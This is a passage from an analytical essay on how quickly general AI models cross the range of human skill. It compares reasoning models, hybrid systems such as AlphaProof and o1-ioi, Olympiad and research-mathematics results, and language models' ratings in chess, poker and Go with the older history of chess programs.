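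One critic objected that the loop may not transfer to real work, which matters for the choice of reference class. Chain-of-thought prompting helps with many kinds of problems, so it brings many crossings forward at once. If each field needs its own scaffold, the crossings depend on when somebody builds one, much as they did when each game needed its own program. But a scaffold takes far less work than a chess program did, and Poetiq's loop also worked with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

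### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The output looks much like that from chain-of-thought prompting, but these reasoning models improved through new training as well as longer answers. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and math tests as a tenfold increase in training computation would have given. Many of the single methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed gave gains in the same range.

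Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor therefore mixes the effects of training and use, a problem avoided by comparing one model at different settings. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. That gain of about 12 points came from use alone, but the rise from GPT-4o's 5 percent also reflected differences in training. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as saying that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* adds that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced such scores.

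### Three dates for one crossing

A crossing can have separate dates for when developers trained the model, when somebody found the method that revealed the ability, and when the result became affordable. ARC-AGI-1 shows how far apart these dates can be. OpenAI had finished training o3-preview by December 20, 2024, when Chollet announced the results, but only the high-computation setting passed 85 percent, the threshold used here. That setting cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5.

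Customers couldn't buy that result, because the o3 OpenAI later released differed substantially from the preview, as The Decoder reports. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at roughly $12 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the preview's cost. So AI passed 85 percent in 2024 if cost doesn't matter, and in late 2025 if the limit is $20 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro still did not do it as cheaply as a person.

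In this example the training and the demonstration may have been close together, but people can also discover a method long after a model is trained. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and chain-of-thought prompting appeared in 2022. For any test that GPT-3 could pass only by writing out its reasoning, the training date would be about two years before the discovery date.

The right crossing date to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. A government worried about a well-funded attacker should use the earliest demonstration at any cost, and should allow for methods nobody has found yet. An employer deciding whether to hire needs the date when AI becomes affordable. A researcher studying how quickly training improves models should hold the method and the budget fixed.

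Mixing these dates can distort estimates of traversal time. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year, the human range runs from 50 to 90, and elicitation adds 10 points throughout. AI takes four years to cross the range with or without elicitation. But a researcher who dates the start from plain prompts and the end from the best available scaffold will get three years. This mistake is easy to make with benchmark records, because testers' methods have improved along with the models.

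The measured speed of a crossing also depends on which fixed budget is used, because newer models gain more from extra computation. For models from the past year, AISI estimates that the time horizon on computer security tasks has grown about 60 percent faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that ratio held across a whole human range, a crossing that took four years at the smaller budget would take two and a half at the larger one.

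Chess programs had a simpler version of the same problem. Searching ten times as long helps a program about as much as running on a computer ten times as fast. Thompson and colleagues estimate the gain at roughly 240 rating points. Deep Blue crossed the human range expensively nine years before Rybka did so cheaply. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of a similar score fell 390-fold in one year. Chess programs' computing power grew 38 percent a year, a rate at which a 390-fold gain would have taken about 18 years. Chess software improved too, but the smartphone contest Regan describes suggests a saving of around fiftyfold in a decade. Language models probably became cheaper so much faster because developers could train a new model to do efficiently what the previous one had done by brute force.

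A fair comparison would match Deep Blue with o3-preview's expensive run, and Rybka with models that ordinary customers can afford. Chess programs took decades to cross the human range by either standard, so the choice of standard matters much less for chess than for language models, which may cross the range in a few years.

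## Systems that join a language model to search or special training

A *hybrid system* combines a language model with search, a formal checker or training for one field. Several of the best AI results in mathematics and programming since 2024 came from hybrids. These systems don't fit neatly into either reference class. Their language models learned from broad text, as foundation models do, but people built the rest of each system for a narrow purpose, as they once built chess programs.

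### A model that proposes proof steps

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. At each point in a proof, Lean lists the known facts and what remains to be proved. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads this, suggests next steps and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the suggestions. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search concentrates on the partial proofs that seem closest to completion.

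AlphaZero chose its moves in chess and Go in much the same way, but a single step can split a proof into several parts, and AlphaProof then has to prove all of them.

The network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean. It then learned by trial and error. Far too few problems existed in Lean for this, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. A bad translation did no harm, because it still gave the program a statement to prove or disprove. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), or 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

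If searching doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem. It generates simpler, more general or otherwise related versions and trains on them until it can solve the original. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of computation. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | Past Mathematical Olympiad problems (no geometry) | Putnam problems |
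|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Practice on related problems | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Practice on related problems | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The result in the last row took 360,000 times as much computation as the result in the first. Even with that much computation, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

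### A model that writes competing programs

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write programs. Suppose a mathematician wants to place 11 points in a square so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The mathematician gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that places the points badly, and an evaluator, a program that measures the smallest distance between any two points.

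A language model then changes some of the better programs so far. The evaluator scores each new version, and the system keeps the best and repeats the process. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares this loop to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes using the system to speed up encryption software, adds that the system keeps the surviving programs varied so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

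The loop runs without a mathematician, but setting it up can take a lot of work. If the evaluator in the example forgot to check that the points were inside the square, the winning program would soon spread them far beyond it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints like this one and working out how to score solutions. Each new problem needs an evaluator, so AlphaEvolve can't work on problems for which nobody can write one.

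### A strategy built for one contest

OpenAI built o1-ioi to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave o1, a general reasoning model, more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. OpenAI's researchers then designed a strategy for the contest's rules.

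Each IOI problem has several subtasks that earn points separately, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The researchers split the problems into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote 256 test inputs per subtask, and software grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. The software ranked the groups using the test results and a learned scoring function, with weights the researchers had tuned on earlier contests. It then submitted the top programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

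In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the strategy did not select enough of them.

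### How o3 overtook it

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, beat o1-ioi without the special strategy. The table gives ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, in simulated contests.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
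| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training raised o1's rating by 134 points and the strategy raised it by another 407, so three-quarters of the gain came from people's choices about how to use the model. Its successor, o3, was rated 510 points higher still, without the extra training or the strategy.

On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold, with the normal 50 submissions. It made only about 1,000 attempts at each whole problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 had learned during training to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution.

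The comparison is limited because OpenAI ran o3 on these problems after the contest, using a version with newer training data. That data ended before the contest, though, and a search found no sign of the problems in it. OpenAI also used much more computation to train o3 than o1, so although o3 needed fewer attempts, it did not necessarily use less computation overall.

Hand-built strategies are still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking many attempts to get a gold-level score on the 2025 IOI from gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download.

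### From silver to gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

General models also overtook a hybrid at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, and a rule-based program works out what follows from them. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 won gold.

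AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five contestants solved, but each took it two to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total. Experts had to translate every problem into formal language by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

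Specialized systems still seemed ahead shortly before the 2025 contest. Epoch AI noted that the best general language models could solve only two of the six problems in a similar American contest, while Google DeepMind's system had solved four of six in 2024. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalled offering to bet on gold about two months before the contest. A colleague put the chance at less than one in three.

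Two general models then reached the gold standard in July 2025, working in ordinary language and without Lean.

| System | Year | Score (out of 42) | Time | Known help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 | From 19 seconds to three days per problem | Experts translated the problems |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Selected solutions to other problems, and general hints |
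| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | None reported during the contest |

The 2025 models took less time but may not have used less computation, because both companies had their models explore many lines of reasoning in parallel. Neither company published the total computation used.

The hybrid and the general models were both weak in combinatorics. AlphaProof failed both combinatorics problems in 2024, and the one problem that the 2025 models failed was also in combinatorics. A year later, this no longer held the best models back. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

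It is less clear how general the 2025 winners were. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave its model extra reinforcement learning that drew on theorem-proving data, as well as the selected solutions and hints. In The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, a Google DeepMind researcher says that a Deep Think system without the Olympiad material or instructions could get the same score. But the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5 percent, so Deep Think's extra training and longer reasoning made a large difference.

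OpenAI's core team had three people, who spent about two months on the final stage of the work and relied on much larger groups in the company. Brown had spent years on systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, and said on the podcast that the team had avoided building another system that could do only one task. Its new methods were meant for any work in which answers are hard to check. In a thread that Willison quotes, Brown contrasts this approach with earlier AI milestones in games, where researchers typically spent years on a system that did little else.

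### New mathematics in 2026

In 2026, both general AI models and teams of AI agents began to solve large numbers of open mathematical problems, which had no known solutions, unlike Olympiad problems.

In February, OpenAI (2026) attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and judged that at least five of its model's proofs were probably correct. People interacted with the model manually during the attempt. In May, the company announced that a model had disproved a conjecture related to a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had not trained this general-purpose reasoning model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

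OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results in fields ranging from group theory to lattice cryptography. An early version of OpenAI's Astra model found all ten solutions using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then worked with the model to write up the arguments, and the model formalized each one in Lean. Lean checked the finished arguments, whereas AlphaProof had relied on it at every step of the search.

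On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with 372 results, its largest release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. Almost all came from one agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and produced a result for roughly 9 percent of them.

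A single prompt can still contain a lot of human work. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one OpenAI proof was scaffolding to get the model to put in enough effort. But a prompt like that is much easier to reuse on another problem than an AlphaEvolve evaluator is.

Google mostly used teams of agents. Its Cogentic system runs several agents on Gemini 4, and Google Research posted six of the system's papers on November 25. Their results include a faster guaranteed method for factoring large numbers and a better way to approximate equilibria in games. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Cogentic worked from the bare problem statements, with no mathematician involved.

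A week later, Google DeepMind published two number theory papers that did involve a mathematician, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University. The longer paper proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems, and an object called the class group measures how badly. Cohen and Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups. Mathematicians had proved the case for the prime 3 in 1971 but had since been unable to prove the case for 5. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the work used two agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, and that Cogentic translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, which checked them. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic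 also generated the arguments.

| Date (2026) | Result | System | Known human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture disproved | One general model | Choosing the problems |
| August | Ten results in several fields | One general model | Choosing the problems and helping write the papers |
| October | 372 results | One general model, mostly with one prompt | Choosing the problems and writing the prompt |
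| November | Six papers | Team of agents | Supplying the problem statements |
| December | Two papers in number theory | Teams of agents and Lean | One mathematician as collaborator |

The agent teams' contribution is hard to measure because Google and OpenAI worked on different problems with different models, and nobody has published a comparison in which Gemini 4 tries the Cohen–Lenstra problem alone. The lack of a comparison also makes Pagano's contribution hard to isolate, especially since Cogentic had produced new results without a mathematician only a week earlier.

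### Three ways to classify a hybrid

A forecaster counting how often general AI has reached a high human level needs a rule for deciding which of these systems count as general. One rule counts a result as general if its main network is a foundation model or a version of one. Another counts it if the whole system could move to a different field given only a new request in ordinary words. A stricter rule counts it only if developers did little field-specific work, either during training or afterward.

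The table applies these rules to eight systems.

| System | By trained model | By whole system | By effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Special | Special | Special |
| AlphaEvolve | General | Special | Special |
| o1-ioi | General | Special | Special |
| o3 | General | General | Unclear |
| Gemini Deep Think, Olympiad version | General | General | Special |
| OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model | General | General | Unclear |
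| OpenAI's October 2026 model | General | General | Unclear |
| Cogentic, December 2026 | General | Unclear | Unclear |

Seven of the eight systems are general when classified by the trained model, and four or five are when classified by the whole system. None is clearly general when classified by effort, and at most four could be, because companies rarely publish how much of a model's training was aimed at mathematics or programming.

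Some of these labels are debatable. AlphaProof's network could only write Lean proofs, but general Gemini models translated its training problems and guessed its answers. The Deep Think result would probably count as general by effort if Google had entered the version without the Olympiad material. All eight systems come from two companies, so even the count of seven includes far fewer than seven independent cases.

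Excluding hybrids changes the number of crossings much more than their dates. AI reached the silver standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 if hybrids count, and in 2025 if only general systems do. In programming, o1-ioi could reach the IOI gold threshold in 2024 with extra submissions, and by February 2025 OpenAI had reported that o3 could reach it under the normal rules. Because general models caught up within about a year, excluding hybrids doesn't support a forecast that the crossing takes decades.

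As with crossing dates, the best rule depends on the forecast. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should count any system that has it. Someone forecasting whether many fields will cross the human range together should classify whole systems, because improvements to a system that can move between fields carry over from one field to another. The effort rule bears most directly on the dispute over reference classes, since chess, Go and draughts each needed people to build a separate program, but it has the least public evidence.

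### Where the special work went

The two cases in which general models overtook hybrids can be interpreted in different ways. The specialized parts may have been temporary, needed only while the models were too weak to do the work alone. Or the specialized work may have moved into training, where outsiders can't see it.

The evidence mostly favors the temporary reading for the parts that people built around the models. OpenAI's researchers designed a procedure for testing o1-ioi's programs, and o3 learned a version of it without being given one. Deep Think didn't need Lean, and apparently it didn't need its Olympiad hints either. o3 also improved outside contests, scoring 22.8 points higher than o1 on the software test SWE-bench Verified, with no special strategy for either model. In September 2025, two months after the Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached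 gold level at the world finals of a university programming contest (Breuer, 2025).

The training is harder to judge. OpenAI credits o3's success to more reinforcement learning but doesn't say how much of it was on programming problems, which are unusually easy to grade automatically. Google's extra training for the Olympiad included theorem-proving data. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) shows how much special work a developer can still put into a contest: collecting contest problems, generating examples of reasoning, training models on them by imitation and reinforcement, and then having the models refine their answers repeatedly. A user who saw only the finished model would find it hard to tell which of its abilities came from this work.

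If the special parts were temporary, a hybrid crossing the human range is an early sign that general models will cross it too, perhaps about a year later. If the work moved into training, progress in each field still depends on somebody doing that work, as in Burnham's contingent world. Even so, two months of work by three people with a strong general model is much less than the years that researchers spent on a single game.

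Both readings are probably partly right, with less special work done around the models and an unknown amount done in training them. The one-year gap also comes from only two contests, both with clearly defined problems, plenty of past examples and agreed ways to grade answers. If a hybrid surpassed the best experts at negotiating contracts or managing a hospital, general models might take much longer to follow, because developers would have far less training data.

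## General models tested on the specialists' old tasks

Most benchmarks for language models are tasks that the old programs never attempted, so the two records usually cover different kinds of work. Chess avoids this problem because a general model can play the same game. Researchers can rate the model against opponents of known strength and see how far it has come through the human range, which chess programs took 40 to 49 years to cross.

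### Three ways a language model can play chess

A general model can play chess without chess software, by reading the position as text and writing a move. Only this kind of play tests whether a general model has become good at chess.

In 2024, Google DeepMind trained a Transformer, the network design behind language models, on nothing but chess. The network had 270 million parameters and learned from 10 million games that the chess engine Stockfish had annotated. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess without searching ahead. Because it can only play chess, it belongs with the single-task systems, even though it shares a design with GPT-4.

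A general model can also call a chess engine or write one. A model that passes every position to Stockfish will play as well as Stockfish, which is far better than any human. That result helps show what AI can get done, but it measures the model's use of tools rather than its own skill at chess.

Some systems combine a general model with a specialist one. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a chess network with 240 million parameters to a small general language model and trained the combined system to choose and explain moves. They estimate its rating at 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess. Most of that strength depends on the chess network. At an early stage of training, the full system was rated 1782, while a version given a text description of the board in place of the chess network was rated 514,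 the same as a model that lost all 32 of its games. The combined system's rating therefore shouldn't count as a general model's.

### From illegal moves to strong club play

Chess programs have the rules built in, so they don't make illegal moves. A language model has to work out from text where every piece stands, and early models often got this wrong. Saplin's *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* tested models against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. None of the models won a game, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves.

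*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) extended this test to 44 models, each playing 30 games. Reasoning models won 45 percent of their games on average, and only o3 won every game. The other models won 0.7 percent of their games and lost 72 percent because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move.

The longest record on one scale comes from a hobbyist's website, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. Models play each other and a few engines with fixed ratings, including some that imitate human players of a given strength. A model may try again after one illegal move, but a second illegal move loses the game. A player that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, and models that play worse can have ratings below zero.

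| Model | Released | Rating | Legal on first try (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 47.8 | 299 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6 | 118 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | 83.5 | 211 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 92.9 | 83 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 99.2 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 92.8 | 48 |
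| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | November 2025 | 1963 | 99.7 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | February 2026 | 2178 | 99.7 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 1996 | 99.5 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | November 2026 | 1867 | 98.2 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2243 | 99.8 | 13 |

Small differences in the share of legal moves have a large effect over a whole game. If errors are independent, a model that makes legal moves 86.9 percent of the time has about a 0.4 percent chance of playing 40 moves without attempting an illegal one. At 99.8 percent, the chance is about 92 percent.

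The ratings are rough. Gemini 4 Carbon's is based on 13 games and has a 95 percent interval from 2038 to 2449. Other tests suggest how much the ratings depend on the setup. Bhaskar and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, very near the website's figure, but they put GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, compared with the website's 1587. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a leaderboard that gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 1869. At least one other benchmark rates Gemini 3.1 Pro as low as 1149, a casual player's level, though that scale may not match human ratings.

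Even by the higher figures, general models are well below the best human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2201 implies an expected score of about 4.5 percent against the median grandmaster.

### How fast general models are moving through the range

Lichess ratings are higher than the official ratings that AI Impacts used for its range of 800 (a beginner) to 2882 (Magnus Carlsen). The website's rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2132, which is 64 percent of the way up that range. The interval around its rating runs from about half to three-quarters of the way up. Chess programs took about 23 years to reach a similar point, around 1980, shortly before the first of them earned a master's rating.

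The start is harder to date. In December 2024 o1 played worse than the random player. Four months later o3 had a rating of 1334 on the website, while Kolasani and colleagues estimated 758 for o3 at low effort, on a scale based on Chess.com. Both figures fit a weak player not far above the bottom of the range. Counting from o3, general models covered nearly two-thirds of the range in 19 months, roughly 14 times as fast as the old programs.

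GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, complicates this. It plays chess about as well as an engine that imitates human amateurs, and it does so by continuing the text of a game, without reasoning before it moves. If it counts, general models entered the human range more than three years ago and then stalled, because no model on the website's list beat its rating until Gemini 3 Pro came out 26 months later. *ChessArena* (2025) likewise found that none of the models it tested could beat the amateur-level engine. Counting from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct makes the crossing look about half as fast, though still several times faster than the old programs' crossing.

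From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the best converted rating rose by about 400 points in a year. At that pace, a general model would cross the remaining third and reach Carlsen's level in under two years. But most of the rise came in the first three months, and at the pace since February 2026, reaching his level would take about six years. Counting from o3, the whole crossing would then take roughly three and a half to eight years. There are too few games to tell which pace is right, but at either one the crossing would take far less than 40 years.

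Some of the speed comes from how much the models think before each move. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium effort, which costs $0.26 per game, and 1963 at high effort, which costs $2.19, so it gained 1,340 points for about eight times the money. Chess programs gained around 240 points from ten times the computing power. This comparison favors the language model because part of its gain came from making fewer illegal moves, which chess programs don't need to do and a model can't repeat once it has stopped making them. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing measurable beyond medium effort.

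### What the models had read

Chess is unusually well represented in text. People have recorded millions of games in standard notation and written a huge amount of commentary on them, so a model could play a good opening from memory with very little understanding of the game.

Developers have also deliberately trained their models on chess. Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4 nevertheless has a rating of only 6, probably because the chat format did not bring out what it had learned. Willison describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by adding three examples to the prompt and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. With an ordinary prompt on the website, GPT-4o loses to the random player more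 often than it wins. The date when language models reached amateur strength therefore depends heavily on how they are prompted.

Comparing a model's play in familiar and unfamiliar positions helps separate memory from skill. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all made more illegal moves as positions grew less like those in ordinary games. The newer models made fewer errors overall, with illegal moves in 75 percent of positions for GPT-3.5, 41 percent for GPT-4o and 34 percent for GPT-5. In the website's full games, GPT-5 made almost no illegal moves at medium effort. The two tests used different positions and amounts of reasoning, but the gap suggests that ordinary games overstate how well a model can handle positions in general.

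The other approach is to write new puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 computer-generated positions that appear in no other source, each with a single best move. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model found fewer than 40 percent of these moves. Five people with ratings from 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40 and 75 percent. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, so the best model was probably a little weaker than the weakest of the five people.

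That agrees fairly well with the game ratings. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest player at the time, had a converted rating of about 1735. If it had played mostly from memory, it should have done much worse on new puzzles than people with similar ratings. Twenty puzzles per person is a crude baseline, though. One of the best scores came from a player rated 2035, while a player rated 2265 got only half right.

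### Poker and Go

Other games show whether models that are strong at chess are also strong elsewhere. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle, where general models play each other without tools. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. In two-player poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, swapping cards halfway so that luck would mostly cancel out.

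Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and eighth of ten in poker, where it lost money. GPT-5.2 won the poker comfortably and came fourth in chess. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom in chess and fourth in poker. Across the ten models that played both games, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.16, compared with a median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but chess and poker clearly don't measure a single talent for games, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also conclude. They didn't include human players, so their results can't date a crossing in poker, a game in which specialized programs beat leading professionals years ago.

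The evidence on Go is older and thinner. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) measures how often a model picks a good move in a set of Go positions. A specialized network that imitates beginners scored 67.4 percent, and one that imitates players of the highest rank scored 87.8 percent. General models scored far below the beginner network, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 34 percent. But that model dates from February 2025, when general models were also very bad at chess, so this result doesn't establish that Go still lags behind.

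In the same work, a language model that the researchers trained on Go scored 88.6 percent, level with the top network, and kept its general abilities. Ten months earlier, *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) had described Go as poorly suited to language models and too expensive to teach them, and had tested only simpler skills such as predicting the board after a move. Picking good moves in separate positions is easier than playing a whole game, in which one blunder can undo a hundred good moves. Even so, the training taught the model a Go skill that general models almost entirely lacked.

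Having a language model write the Go program has been less successful. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested programs written this way on a 13×13 board against KataGo, a leading Go engine. The best scored between 2 and 15 percent, depending on how much KataGo could search. A model that called KataGo would have done far better.

### Common skill and separate effort

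General models' chess performance mostly hasn't risen along with their other scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that models passed experts on scientific and technical tests in May 2025, when the best reasoning model at chess played at the level of a weak amateur. This is evidence against a single ability underlying all of a model's scores, because such an ability should have improved chess too.

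OpenAI's models are the clearest case. On the website, o3 (April 2025) is rated 1334, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) is rated 1072, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) is rated at most 523 at any effort setting. Over the same year, OpenAI's models were getting better at most other work. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 1587 in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 1996 in September. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a different benchmark, so the fall may partly reflect how the website runs its games. But a year without progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single ability raises every score.

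By contrast, the rating of Google's models rose from 345 to 1963 in the five months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. During that time, Google launched a public chess contest for language models, and Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the first exhibition. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presents Gemini's later lead as a sign of rapid progress in models and does not mention any special training in chess. Google may still have done some, since chess would be easy to add to reinforcement learning. An engine can grade every move with very little computation.

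There is also evidence for a common ability. Reasoning models beat other models at chess by a very large margin, although developers built them mainly for work such as mathematics and programming. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between chess results and scores on a competitive programming test. The chess rating of Anthropic's models rose from 1010 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 1867 with Claude Fable 5.2 a year later, though the company has concentrated on coding. Either Anthropic began to train its models on chess, which has no obvious business reason, or better reasoning carried over to the game.

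The chess record fits best somewhere between Burnham's deep and contingent worlds, much like Thomson's picture of tests that share some of their small abilities. General reasoning seems to have been enough to bring models into the human range without a separate program. Their results then varied so much between companies, and between chess and poker, that the rest of their skill probably depended on what each company put into training. Developers rarely disclose that, so the balance between general reasoning and training could be quite different from what the ratings suggest. These tasks are all games, so they are weak evidence about whether a general model can match a specialist at reading eye scans.

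The more important finding for the pace of general AI is that general models improved quickly at chess even though nobody made it a priority. Even if fields advance separately, it doesn't follow that crossing the human range will take several decades. But general models had a large advantage over the programs of 1957. They could learn from millions of recorded games, many with an engine's evaluation of every move, and much of that material exists because chess programs had already crossed the range. Fields where no specialist system has already done so will not have comparable data.

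## Evidence from timed tasks and paid work

Exams, benchmarks and games leave out most of what people do for a living. Language models passed human baselines in many tested fields within a few years, but this doesn't show that paid work will follow the same pattern. Some researchers have measured the length of tasks that models can complete. Others have asked experienced workers to grade models' work, or tried the models on real projects.

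### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon measures its ability by how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

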